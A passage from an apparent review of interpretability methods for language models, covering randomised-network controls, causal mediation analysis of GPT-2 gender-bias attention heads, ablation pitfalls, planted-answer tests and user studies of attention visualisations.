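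Statistical correction does not remove a real signal. A BERT with random weights still gives "terrible" a different vector from "wonderful", and its layers scramble each word in a fairly consistent way. The average over a sentence therefore keeps some trace of the words in it, and a classifier can learn that the trace of "terrible" goes with bad reviews. With enough sentences, this result would pass any correction. The hidden states do contain information about sentiment, even though the network has learned nothing about it. Only a comparison with random networks can distinguish information that is merely present in the hidden states from something a network has learned.

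The paper turns the comparison into a test. The researchers run the analysis once on the trained network and again on B random ones, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible value with 100 networks is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 random networks can give a value just under 0.05.

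With 1,000 film-review sentences, classifiers trained on each layer of the real BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT, although the later layers came closer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since averaging the tokens discards word order and the test could miss a small advantage. But a paper without this control would have reported the large gap between BERT and guessing, most of which was not due to training.

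The control can also support a claim. For parts of speech, the middle layers of BERT beat the random versions, though by much less than they beat always guessing the most common answer. The paper also tested whether Pythia 160M represents where places are, by predicting their latitude and longitude from its hidden states. For this test, it kept the trained vectors for the input tokens and randomised only the layers above them. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After passing through random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 times the random versions' typical variation. So the model builds up some geographical information in its layers, but much of what a classifier finds in them was already in the token vectors.

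Keeping the token vectors changed what the control tested, from whether training mattered to whether the layers added anything. The paper lists other controls, including randomising a single block of layers, rotating the hidden states at random, shuffling the labels and using a partly trained copy of the model. Several of these need no more than one extra run, so the extra computation is a poor reason to leave them out.

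### Good labels for an untrained model

Researchers usually test the labels they give to sparse autoencoder features, so these features might seem safer than single units. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomised control to those tests. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained each autoencoder on the hidden states of one layer, using 100 million tokens of text. They did this for the trained models and for three random versions: the model before training, a version with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, and a version that kept only the trained input and output vectors for tokens.

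They drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. Its score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the random versions overlapped across the layers. Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word got a different vector each time. The scores fell to nearly 0.5, which shows that the test does not give everything a high score. At the smallest model sizes, the random versions did somewhat worse than the trained one, and earlier research on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference. The overlap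 therefore applies to larger models with several layers, which are the ones people most want to explain.

The features help to explain the scores. One feature from the untrained Pythia 6.9B responds to the word "trainers". Its top passages are about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. A feature like this is easy to label and test because the grader only has to look for a word, but the feature responds to that word regardless of its meaning.

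Heap and colleagues measured this narrowness using entropy, which is higher when a feature's activation is spread more widely over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but stayed lower in the random ones. The trained models also had some features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels, which are the features a user would hope to find. An average label score doesn't distinguish them from features that respond to single words.

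The features that autoencoders find in random networks could reflect real structure in the text. Each passage contains only a few of the many possible words, and random layers can preserve this structure. Suppose a hidden state is 2a + b, where a and b are the directions for two words. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives 2Wa + Wb, which is still a sum of two directions with the same strengths. An autoencoder that finds Wa and Wb has found something that is really in the network. Heap and colleagues consider this possibility and show with small artificial examples that random networks may even make such structure sharper.

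This is a good defence of the features, but it doesn't make the scores evidence about learning. A high score may mean only that a word is still recognisable after several layers of arithmetic. Heap and colleagues conclude that these scores can't show that autoencoders succeed on trained models, not that autoencoders fail on them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite control, keeping the trained language model and making parts of the autoencoder random. In Gemma 2 2B, the labels of fully trained features averaged 0.90 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers forced every feature's direction to stay within 37 degrees of its random starting point, the average was about 0.87, but that limit still leaves plenty of room for learning. A stricter version fixed at random which hidden states activate each feature and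 let the autoencoder learn only the thresholds and output directions. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

The same paper shows that having many candidates is a problem for features as well as for the 144 heads. Each autoencoder for Gemma had 73,728 features. A common test picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive reviews from negative ones, and measures its accuracy. In one comparison, features with random directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues observe that with so many features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

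Other scores may be better at separating trained features from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several scores on features from an image model, using pictures that people had annotated with concepts. Its own matching scores and one other fell sharply when the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with an untrained one or with random activations. Another score was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Until someone repeats this test on language models, a user who sees a high label score should ask what score a random network would get.

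### From an example to a claim

Suppose a BertViz user notices that one head links "are" to "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work like this from its statistical demands. They apply once the user wants to claim that the head links verbs to their subjects.

The first step is to write down the claim and what would count as failure. Here the claim might be that in English sentences with a noun between subject and verb, this head gives the subject more weight than any other word before the verb. Writing it down settles in advance how to treat ties, attention sinks and two-token subjects. Any of these could otherwise become a reason to discard a sentence that contradicts the claim.

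The user then needs to test the claim on sentences they did not use to find the head, chosen by a rule such as "the first 200 in the corpus that fit the description". A second corpus should contain a very different kind of text, such as Quora questions if the first contains novels. If the claim holds in only one corpus, the user can still report it for that kind of text.

Random sentences are not enough, because most of them fit several explanations at once. The user should list simpler rules that the head might be following and write sentences that separate them:

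| Sentence | Subject | First noun | Nearest noun | Four words back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet are | keys | keys | cabinet | keys |
| In the hall the keys to the cabinet are | keys | hall | cabinet | keys |
| In the hall the keys to the old wooden cabinet are | keys | hall | cabinet | the |

The original sentence rules out only the nearest-noun rule. Each rule gives a different answer for the third. Counterexamples matter just as much for labels. Suppose a feature responds only to trucks but is labelled "vehicles". Its top passages all fit the label, and randomly chosen passages rarely mention any vehicle, so the label will look accurate until someone tries a sentence about a bicycle. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checks whether a label's score falls when the label is too broad. One common score, which compares top examples with random ones, failed this check,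 while F1 passed.

People who judge the pictures or the sentences shouldn't know which ones are supposed to show the pattern. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, warns that confirmation bias is a particular risk when developers judge their own systems. *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues) describes a simple procedure for this, called the line-up. A viewer tries to pick out the real plot from among others made from data with no real effect. With 20 plots, the default in R Documentation's *The line-up protocol*, a random guess has a 5% chance of being right. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) adds a "Rorschach" exercise, in which people look only at plots of noise and learn how much structure they tend to see in it.

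In a line-up for attention, other heads from the same model would be better decoys than heads from random networks. Training produces attention sinks, so a viewer could pick out the real head among random ones by its thick lines to the first token, without noticing anything about subjects.

Random networks are still useful for the numerical control if the user repeats the whole search on them, finding the best head in each network on the original sentences and then testing it on the new ones. Comparing the chosen head only with the head in the same position in a random network would be unfair, because the user selected the chosen head as the best of 144.

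The last step is to report everything, including how many heads and sentences the user looked at before choosing, and which tests failed. An honest report might read: "We chose this head from 144 after viewing 12 sentences. It gave the subject the most weight in 131 of 200 new sentences from newspapers and 88 of 200 from novels. The first-noun rule was right in 96 of the newspaper sentences and 90 of those from novels. The best heads from 100 random networks were right in at most 61 from either source." These invented figures would support the claim for newspapers but not for novels, where the head did no better than the much simpler first-noun rule. They would not show that the model uses the head to choose "are", because testing that requires an intervention.

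## Testing a reading by intervention and against known answers

Vig inferred from a BertViz picture that the GPT-2 head linking "She" to "nurse" and "He" to "doctor" is a source of gender bias. The picture isn't enough to establish this, and testing the inference requires changing the head and seeing whether the output changes.

### Writing down a prediction that can fail

The claim "This head is a source of gender bias" is too vague to test. A testable version names the component, the change to it, the expected effect and another component for comparison. Vig didn't number the head, but later research identified it as head 10 in layer 5. The prediction might be: "In the prompt 'The doctor asked the nurse a question. She', we will replace the attention weights from 'She' in head 10 of layer 5 with the weights that head gives from 'He' when the prompt ends in 'He'. Continuations that suit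 the doctor will become more likely relative to those that suit the nurse. The same change to head 3 in layer 5 will have less effect."

Naming the head and the effect in advance prevents the researcher from switching to whichever head or continuation turns out to change.

A good comparison head has weights that differ between the two prompts about as much as head 10's do, but don't link the pronoun to either person. If its weights were nearly the same for both pronouns, swapping them would change almost nothing, and even a small effect from head 10 would look large by comparison. The researcher can also run the test in reverse by putting the weights from the "She" prompt into the "He" prompt, which should push the continuation towards the nurse.

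### Removing, replacing and editing

*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways to disable a component: setting its values to zero, replacing them with a baseline such as an average, or replacing them with the values from another input.

Replacing a head's output with zero, with its average, or with its value from another input can give very different results. Suppose one unit of the output is 5.2 after "She" and 4.8 after "He", and averages 5.0 over ordinary text. After "She", setting the unit to zero changes it by 5.2, using the average changes it by 0.2, and using the value from "He" changes it by 0.4. If later layers depend on a value near 5, setting it to zero may garble the continuation even though the head barely distinguishes the pronouns. Swapping in the value from the other pronoun tests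 only whether the difference between the two pronouns affects the model's output through this head.

A researcher can swap either the head's attention weights or its whole output between two prompts. Swapping only the weights averages the same value vectors in different proportions, so it directly tests the lines that BertViz draws. Swapping the output also brings in the other prompt's value vectors. Both swaps need prompts whose tokens line up, and one reason to compare "She" with "He" is that each is a single token.

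Editing a hidden state is usually a bigger change, because every later layer can use what is stored there. The edit can replace the whole state, one unit or one direction. For example, if the direction (1, 0) distinguishes the pronouns, removing it from the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

### Direct and indirect effects

In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues tested GPT-2's attention heads by swapping their weights. Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In their example, a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects the disease. The drug therefore acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin. In GPT-2, the pronoun corresponds to the drug and the attention head to the aspirin. A model is much easier to study than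 a patient because researchers can run the same prompt with and without the change.

Most of their evidence on heads came from Winobias, a set of sentences about people in different occupations. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The researchers calculated

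y = p(was screaming) / p(was caring)

and then changed "she" to "he". If the model associates nurses with women and farmers with men, y should rise. They measured each effect as the new y divided by the original y, minus 1. With invented values for y, the calculation for one head looks like this:

| Pronoun in the prompt | Pronoun that supplies the head's weights | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | she | 0.50 | None (original) |
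| he | he | 0.70 | Total: 0.40 |
| he | she | 0.65 | Direct: 0.30 |
| she | he | 0.55 | Indirect: 0.10 |

The indirect effect is the part of the total effect that passes through the head. For GPT-2's heads, the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, though this is not guaranteed in a network with non-linear steps.

For the smallest GPT-2, the average total effect was 0.249, so changing the pronoun raised y by about 25%. This figure comes from 87 of 160 prompts, because the researchers dropped those with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of those with a positive one. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the study, gives the average over all 160 as 0.115. Filtering is reasonable for finding where an effect arises, since there has to be an effect to trace. But it exaggerates how biased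 the model is. It would give a positive average even for a model with no consistent bias, and GPT-2 with random weights scored 0.066.

### Was the pictured head among them?

Head 10 in layer 5 ranks second in the paper's list of the ten heads with the largest indirect effects, behind head 8 in the same layer. The longer paper confirms that this is the head Vig had picked out by eye.

The paper shows each head's effect only in a chart, but gives more detail about groups of heads. When Vig and colleagues swapped the weights of all 144 heads at once, the indirect effect was larger than the direct one, so attention carried more than half of the total. They then built a set of heads by repeatedly adding the one that increased the effect most. Ten heads matched the effect of all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. Many of the other heads reduce the effect, which helps a small set match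 the whole model. In a network with random weights, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads.

Vig's guess was therefore more accurate than the evidence in 2019 could show. The head does carry some of the bias, but so do several others, and some of those would have been hard for a viewer to spot. In the example the researchers show, head 10 links the pronoun to the person who fits the stereotype. Head 8, which has a larger effect, attends to the words just after that person. Head 6 in layer 4, third on the list, attends to the other person. Someone browsing BertViz for lines between "she" and "nurse" would probably have missed heads 8 and 6. Head 8 may be using information about the nurse that earlier layers moved to the words after "nurse".

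Some of the effect doesn't depend on the model linking the pronoun to anyone. Vig and colleagues point out that "she" might make "was caring" more likely than "he" does, whatever occupations the sentence mentions. This would also be a gender bias, but a different one from the bias shown in the visualisation.

The choice of prompts also matters. Chintam and colleagues used 5,083 sentences such as "The nurse said that", where the model must choose a pronoun rather than work out whom it refers to. They replaced the heads' outputs at the last position with those from "The man said that", or from "The woman said that" for occupations associated with men. Five heads appeared in the results of all three search methods they tried. Most of the heads were in the final layers. They say the selected heads were in the later half of the model, so head 10 in layer 5 was apparently not among them.

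Chintam and colleagues suggest that the different datasets explain the disagreement with the earlier study. Swapping outputs instead of weights may also have contributed. The phrase "the heads responsible for gender bias in GPT-2" is too broad for either set. The evidence for head 10 concerns what the model writes after a pronoun that could refer to either of two people.

### Changing units one at a time

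Vig and colleagues also edited hidden states. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3% and "she" about 22%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional increase in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. The average over 2,873 such sentences was 112.3 for the smallest GPT-2.

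The researchers then left "nurse" in the prompt and replaced units of its hidden states with their values from "man". The effects of replacing one unit at a time added up to only 4.0. Replacing all the units together gave the full effect of 112.3, as it must, because the prompts differ only in the occupation. About 4% of the units were enough to match the full effect, and more than half of those were in the token vectors or the first layer.

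Vig and colleagues concluded that the units strengthen each other's effects, but the way they measured those effects could explain much of the gap. Suppose 100 units each raise the ratio by 5%, regardless of what the others do. Their separate effects add up to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, which is an effect of about 130. This gap is close to the one in the study, even though no unit strengthens any other. Whatever the explanation, a researcher who edited one unit and saw almost no change would be wrong to conclude that the hidden state didn't matter.

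### Pushing attention towards function words

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya reported a much broader intervention than swapping one head's weights. They pushed every head in every layer to attend more to function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, to test the idea that these tokens help a model carry information across a sentence. If they do, giving them more attention should help the model.

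They added a constant, δ, to the attention score of every such token before softmax. With δ at 2, the highest value they tried, a function word gets e², or about 7.4, times as much weight as another token with the same original score. At a distance of five tokens, the average attention weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, relative increases of 16% and 24%.

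The results varied between models:

| Model | Random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at longer ones, about zero overall |

Dangal and Shakya concluded that average attention mostly describes a model's behaviour rather than driving it. They think function words contribute through the information in their hidden states, not through the amount of attention they receive. Another of their experiments fits this view. Adding commas between neighbouring content words, as a rough stand-in for clause boundaries, reduced GPT-2's probability for a target word 80 tokens later by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for adding random content words. A new comma adds a hidden state,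 whereas the push only redirects attention to existing ones. But the random words were also inserted at random positions, so the difference could come from the kind of token added, its position, or both.

Checking that the attention had moved before interpreting the results was good practice, and many studies skip it. However, the check covered only a distance of five tokens, while the distances of most interest were 40 to 90. The rise is also surprisingly small for such a strong intervention. The starting values nearly match the paper's averages for all tokens at that distance, so the check may not have isolated function words.

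It is also unclear what behaviour they measured. The paper reports changes in "degradation", but its only formula for degradation describes how attention weights fall with distance. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about what the models write than the paper's conclusion suggests. It also doesn't contradict the result for head 10, because pushing 144 heads in the same direction may help some and disrupt others, and an average would hide those differences.

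### When nothing changes

If GPT-2 still writes a stereotypical continuation after a researcher removes head 10, the head may be irrelevant, or another head may have the same effect. Suppose a later layer acts on the larger of two signals, one from head 9 and one from head 10, and both are 3. Removing either head leaves the larger signal at 3, so the output stays the same. Removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes to the output.

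A backup component may start working only after another component is removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes studies in which removing a component had no effect because other pathways compensated, which researchers call the "hydra effect". Researchers can check for this by removing an attention head while holding all later components at their original values. If removing the head changes the output only when the later components are held fixed, those components were compensating.

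Testing heads in combination helps, but 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and vastly more sets of ten. Adding the most effective head at each step, as Vig and colleagues did, makes the search manageable but can miss two heads that matter only together, because neither looks useful on its own. Chintam and colleagues instead trained a mask over all the heads at once. Four of the ten heads it selected did not appear in the results of the other two methods. The researchers suggest this is because the mask also had to leave the rest of the model's output as unchanged as possible.

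Backup routes can make even successful interventions hard to interpret. If two routes through a network can each produce the same output, two research groups could find different routes and each have experiments to support their finding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this is common in neural networks and that more data of the same kind won't settle which explanation is right. More targeted interventions might settle it, such as blocking one route and then testing the other.

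### When the output changes for the wrong reason

An edit can also change the output by putting the model into a state that it never normally reaches. Suppose a hidden state has two units, with values (1, 0) after "she" and (−1, 0) after "he". The first unit has no effect on later layers. Changing the second would affect them, but it is 0 after both pronouns, so the later layers get no information from either unit about which pronoun the model has read.

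Now a researcher tests the direction halfway between the two units, (1, 1). Replacing the part of the "she" state that lies along this direction with the corresponding part of the "he" state gives (0, −1). This moves the second unit to a value that neither pronoun produces, and the later layers respond to it. If they respond by favouring a continuation that suits "he", the experiment looks like a success, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that, in normal operation, the model stores gender in this direction and uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research showing that edits to part of a hidden state can produce this kind of illusion.

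Comparing the edited values with their usual range is a simple safeguard, and it would have shown that −1 was outside that range. Replacing the whole state with one from a real sentence is safer still. But no swap is completely natural, because giving a head its attention weights from a sentence with "he" while the model processes one with "she" creates a combination the model never produces by itself.

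Changing an output by intervening in one part of a model also doesn't prove that the model normally computes it there. Chintam and colleagues give the example of an intervention method that seemed to locate stored facts in GPT-2 XL. Researchers successfully edited facts at those locations, but later work found that the method did not predict where edits would succeed.

Tests that remove words from the input have similar problems. Deleting most of a sentence leaves a fragment unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may change because the fragment is unusual. The test that Huang and Chan corrected is less drastic because it sets words' vectors to zero at random, but they acknowledge that the altered inputs can still be unlike any real text.

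Their results show why such tests need a random baseline. On film reviews, the uncorrected version of one test gave random importance scores 0.132 and most real methods less than 0.09. The random scores kept about 80 words on average, while most real methods kept about 20. With the correction, the real methods were better on average than random scores at finding words that were enough to preserve the output. But on one dataset they examine in detail, this advantage appeared only when at least half the words remained. On the opposite test, which removes the important words, attention averaged 0.768 and random scores 0.779 for one model, and 0.507 and 0.499 for the other.

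### Planting the answer

In all these tests, researchers try to infer how a model works without knowing the right answer. They can also create a case where they know the answer and check whether a method produces it.

One way to test a method against a known answer is to plant a shortcut in the training data. In the doctor and nurse example, a researcher could invent a word, "zib", and train a copy of GPT-2 on sentences in which a pronoun after "zib" always refers to the first person mentioned, whatever their gender. The researcher would then check that the model had learned the rule by adding "zib" to new sentences. If this reliably switches the continuation from the nurse to the doctor, the model is using "zib". Even if its picture looks sensible, a method that highlights "doctor" and "She" but not "zib" has failed the test.

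The check is essential because a model may not use a shortcut that is present in its data. It may ignore "zib" whenever the stereotype gives the same answer, so the useful sentences are those where "zib" and the stereotype point to different answers. A strange word that always decides the outcome is also unusually easy to find. A harder version might make "zib" count only when it comes before another invented word, so that a method has to pick out both.

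This provides known answers for words in the input but not for heads or units. For those, researchers can compile a program whose steps they know into a transformer, by setting the weights so that the network carries out those steps. One head might find the most recent occupation, and another might copy it to the pronoun. Researchers can then check whether a user's description of each head is right by comparing it with the program.

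The drawback of compiled networks is that they can be much tidier than trained ones. If the compiler gives each quantity its own units, a tool that draws one unit at a time will do well, but this is weak evidence that it will work on a model that spreads each quantity over hundreds of units. Compiled networks are best for catching tools that fail even when the network is tidy.

### Controlling which passage the model uses

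A third approach controls the input text and leaves the model unchanged. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model could answer from memory and added a passage with a different answer. A model asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters might answer "Newport". If it answers "Ankara" after reading a passage that places the headquarters there, it must have used the passage, and a good explanation should highlight it.

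They also used irrelevant passages and pairs of passages, such as one that gives Ankara and another that gives Calgary. They tested four ways of scoring words on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters:

- replacing each word in turn with a blank token and measuring the change in the answer's score
- integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the input changes gradually from blank to the real text
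- the attention weights of the most influential head in the last layer
- MechLight, their own method, which searches all layers for the head that most favours the model's answer over the alternative and then shows its attention weights

MechLight's output is much like a BertViz picture, except that the head's contribution to the answer decides which head to show.

Sun and colleagues measured how much the five highest scores reduced uncertainty about the source of the answer, from 0% (no help) to 100% (no uncertainty left). With one conflicting passage, replacing words typically achieved 19.8% and MechLight 16.5%, while integrated gradients and last-layer attention achieved about 9%. With two passages, MechLight achieved 24.9% and replacing words 17.9%, so even the best methods left most of the uncertainty in place. Integrated gradients and last-layer attention had scored well on the usual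 tests that remove or keep words, which is a good reason not to rely on those tests alone.

All the methods got worse as passages got longer. When there were two long passages, replacing words and integrated gradients also tended to favour the later one, while the two attention methods tended to favour the earlier one. These preferences persisted when the researchers reversed the order of the passages, so a highlight on the first passage may partly reflect its position.

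The answer key can mislabel copying as memory. The passage about Newport County also describes the club as "based in Newport, Wales", so a model that answers "Newport" might have remembered it or copied it from the passage, but the framework counts the answer as memory. An "Ankara" answer doesn't have this problem. MechLight may also have had an advantage, because it chooses its head using the two candidate answers and the model's actual answer. In a test with two passages, that information is almost enough to identify the source.

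This also limits how far the results apply to ordinary use. Someone who sees the answer "Calgary" can search the passages for the word without an explanation method. People need help when a model paraphrases, combines several passages or draws a conclusion that none of them states. In those cases there may be no single correct passage to highlight, and the planted tests offer little evidence about how a method would behave.

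Failure on a planted case is therefore more informative than success, which shows only that the method can pass an easy test. If a method can't find the one passage that contains the answer, there is little reason to trust it on a long document where the evidence is scattered. Researchers could make the cases gradually harder, for instance by replacing "Ankara" with "the Turkish capital", splitting the answer between two passages or adding more text. The lower accuracy on longer passages suggests that the scores would fall, and how quickly they fell would be a better guide to the method's performance on natural text than the score on the easiest version.

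## Evaluating the tools with people

A method can pass every planted test and still lead its users to false conclusions, because people have to interpret what it draws. Only a study of users can measure how often this happens.

Researchers have evaluated these tools by counting visitors, interviewing experts, collecting ratings and asking participants questions with right answers. The table shows how a tool that looks good but misleads people about the model could do well on each measure.

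| What researchers measure | Typical question | How a misleading tool could do well |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | How many people visited or copied the tool? | It is free, attractive and easy to install |
| Expert opinion | What do specialists like, and what would they change? | They like the interface and see only the developers' best examples |
| Trust or helpfulness | How much does this picture make you trust the model? | The highlighted words are the ones people expect |
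| Prediction | What will the model do if this word changes? | Common sense gives the answer without the picture |
| Success at a task | Can users find a fault or make a better decision? | Users copy the model's answer and ignore the picture |

In their survey, Belinkov and Glass could name only three studies in which people had judged visualisations of language models. In their position paper *An Interdisciplinary Perspective on Evaluation and Experimental Design for Visual Text Analytics*, Kucher, Sultanum and colleagues (2022) were still asking for a systematic review of past evaluations, a collection of standard experimental designs and long-term studies of real use. They also point out that "evaluation" means different things in the two fields that build these tools. Language researchers usually compare a model's output with answers that people have marked as correct, while visualisation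 researchers test whether a tool works for its users.

### Visitors, downloads and expert opinion

Strobelt and colleagues put their tool LSTMVis online in June 2016, before publishing the paper, and tracked its use for 300 days. About 5,600 people visited the web page in the first week, roughly half of them from social media, where the developers had advertised it. By the end, the page had about 19,500 views. Only 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of those looked only at the datasets from the introductory video. On GitHub, where programmers share code, around 400 people had marked the project as a favourite and more than 95 had copied it to make their own changes. The developers thought this was reasonable interest for such a specialised tool.

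The figures show that people wanted something like LSTMVis, but they give very little evidence of whether it helped anyone understand a network, since a visitor can watch the video and leave without forming any view about one. Even those who tried the demo mostly saw examples that the developers had picked for their clear patterns. The copies are better evidence of use, and other researchers applied the tool to models of business processes and to vague wording in privacy policies. But the number of copies doesn't show what those users concluded or whether they were right.

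The release was more useful for finding faults in the interface. Several comments suggested that users did not understand the extra marking for units that were "on", so the developers removed it. The tool also reached people outside its intended audience, including a high-school student who was using it to learn about recurrent networks.

The evaluation in AttentionViz relied on separate interviews with four experts, two of whom had also advised the developers earlier. Each expert first saw a short demonstration and some of the developers' findings. Several thought the grid of all heads was the most valuable part. One found the tool easy to use and suggested looking at untrained or corrupted transformers, which would have been a version of the randomised control. Another worried that so many heads and features might overwhelm people.

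The most informative result is that two of the experts noticed for themselves that many GPT-2 heads give most of their attention to the first token, a pattern that Vig and Belinkov had already measured. So the tool can lead people to a true observation. The interviews could not show how often it leads them to false ones, because nobody asked the experts to make claims that the developers could then check. The experts had also seen the developers' interpretations before giving their own views, and most people are fairly polite about a tool when speaking to its developers.

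### Ratings of highlighted text

The three studies that Belinkov and Glass named all date from 2018. In one, *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach and colleagues trained a network to read hospital discharge summaries and assign codes for diagnoses and procedures. They took 100 of its predictions at random and, for each one, used each of four methods to choose a four-word phrase from the summary, with five words of context on either side. They then asked a physician to select every snippet that adequately explained the code and to mark particularly good ones as highly informative.

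| How the method chose the phrase | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| The network's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| A similar network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The similarity method ignores the network and looks for words in the summary that resemble the description of the code. It did about as well as attention, although it had an advantage because the researchers left out cases where no phrase resembled the description, about 12% of the test data. Even so, a method that ignores the network could not have come so close if the physician had been judging what the network relied on. He was judging whether a passage supported the code medically.

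A hospital may well want an answer to that question, since someone who checks a code needs to find the passage that justifies it, regardless of what the network used. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, returned to the same task with a transformer. A companion paper, *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022), reports that each annotator rated snippets as highly informative, informative or irrelevant. Snippets chosen by attention were rated higher than those from a simpler model trained to imitate the transformer. The system predicted codes more accurately than human coders did, but the researchers concluded that it still needed professional coders.

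In *Paying Attention to Attention*, Freeman, Merriman and colleagues (2018) wanted to help customer service staff. Two airlines had chat assistants, and a classifier decided when to hand a customer over to a human agent. The agent could then see the customer's messages, shaded by attention weight, and quickly find out what had gone wrong. In some conversations the weights were almost equal, so every message had the same shade. For these, Freeman and colleagues shaded the messages by how the weights had changed during the conversation. They checked for three kinds of change and gave each message a score of 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, depending on how many occurred.

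Three reviewers rated the new shading on 85 conversations, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (perfect agreement). The average was 6, which the researchers considered adequate. They didn't ask the reviewers to rate any randomly shaded conversations, so it is hard to judge whether 6 is a good score. Many of the conversations were only a few messages long, so random shading would often have picked out a message that seemed important. Equal shading may also have been accurate, since the classifier had given the messages nearly equal weights when it made its decision.

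One conversation shows how ratings can reward the wrong thing. A customer was asking about flying with a pet, and the message "live animal embargos" scored ⅔. Freeman and colleagues suggested that the classifier had reacted to "live" because customers who want a human agent often ask for a "live" representative. If so, the shading had exposed a genuine fault. But a reviewer who knew that the message had nothing to do with wanting an agent would probably disagree with the shading and give it a low mark. (The explanation is also doubtful. Another message, which just said "petsafe", had the same score, and nobody tested the idea by changing the word.)

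This is probably a general problem with scoring agreement. In *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?*, Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues (2026) studied how language models use bug reports to repair software by masking parts of each report and measuring how much the model's code changed. When repairs failed, the models had often relied too heavily on details such as software versions. Developers also marked the important parts of 100 reports, and one model's repairs were more likely to succeed when it relied on the parts they had marked.

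When a model fails, an accurate visualisation of what it relied on will often look wrong to an expert. Experts who are asked whether they agree with the highlighting will then rate it poorly, even though failures are what developers most want to understand. Freeman and colleagues removed the conversations that the classifier got wrong before collecting any ratings.

In the third study, Singh and colleagues (2018) asked people directly about trust. Their paper, *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, introduced a method that shows how a network scores single words and then longer and longer phrases. They recruited 11 graduate students who had taken a machine learning class and showed them four pictures of the same prediction, each made by a different method. The students ranked the pictures by how much each one made them trust the model.

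The new method had the best average rank on both film reviews and photographs, and its lead over each of the others was statistically significant. On photographs it averaged 3.5, where 4 was the best possible. But each set of four pictures showed the same correct prediction by the same model, so the model deserved the same trust whichever picture a student was looking at. The ranking therefore measured how persuasive the pictures were, and a false picture would have ranked just as high if it were equally persuasive.

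### Five medical experts and 1,000 abstracts

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic study on Epistemonikos, a website where doctors look for medical evidence. The site sorts research articles into types, such as systematic reviews and randomised trials. The researchers trained XLNet, a transformer from 2019, to do this, and it performed very well, with an average F1 of 0.97. They built a browser extension that showed the model's predicted type and probability next to each article's abstract.

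Five medical experts from different specialties each classified 200 articles. The extension used one of three displays to show the attention weight of every word in the abstract, or left the text plain as a control:

- a darker background behind words with more weight
- darker letters for words with more weight
- a bar under each word, with its length showing the weight

After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the predicted probability had each been.

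They rated the highlighting low. For systematic reviews, its average rating was 2.58 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. The averages the paper reports for other types of article ranged from 2.03 to 2.34 for the two shaded displays and from 1.57 to 1.63 for bars. Their ratings of the probability averaged above 4 for every type of article and did not differ significantly between displays.

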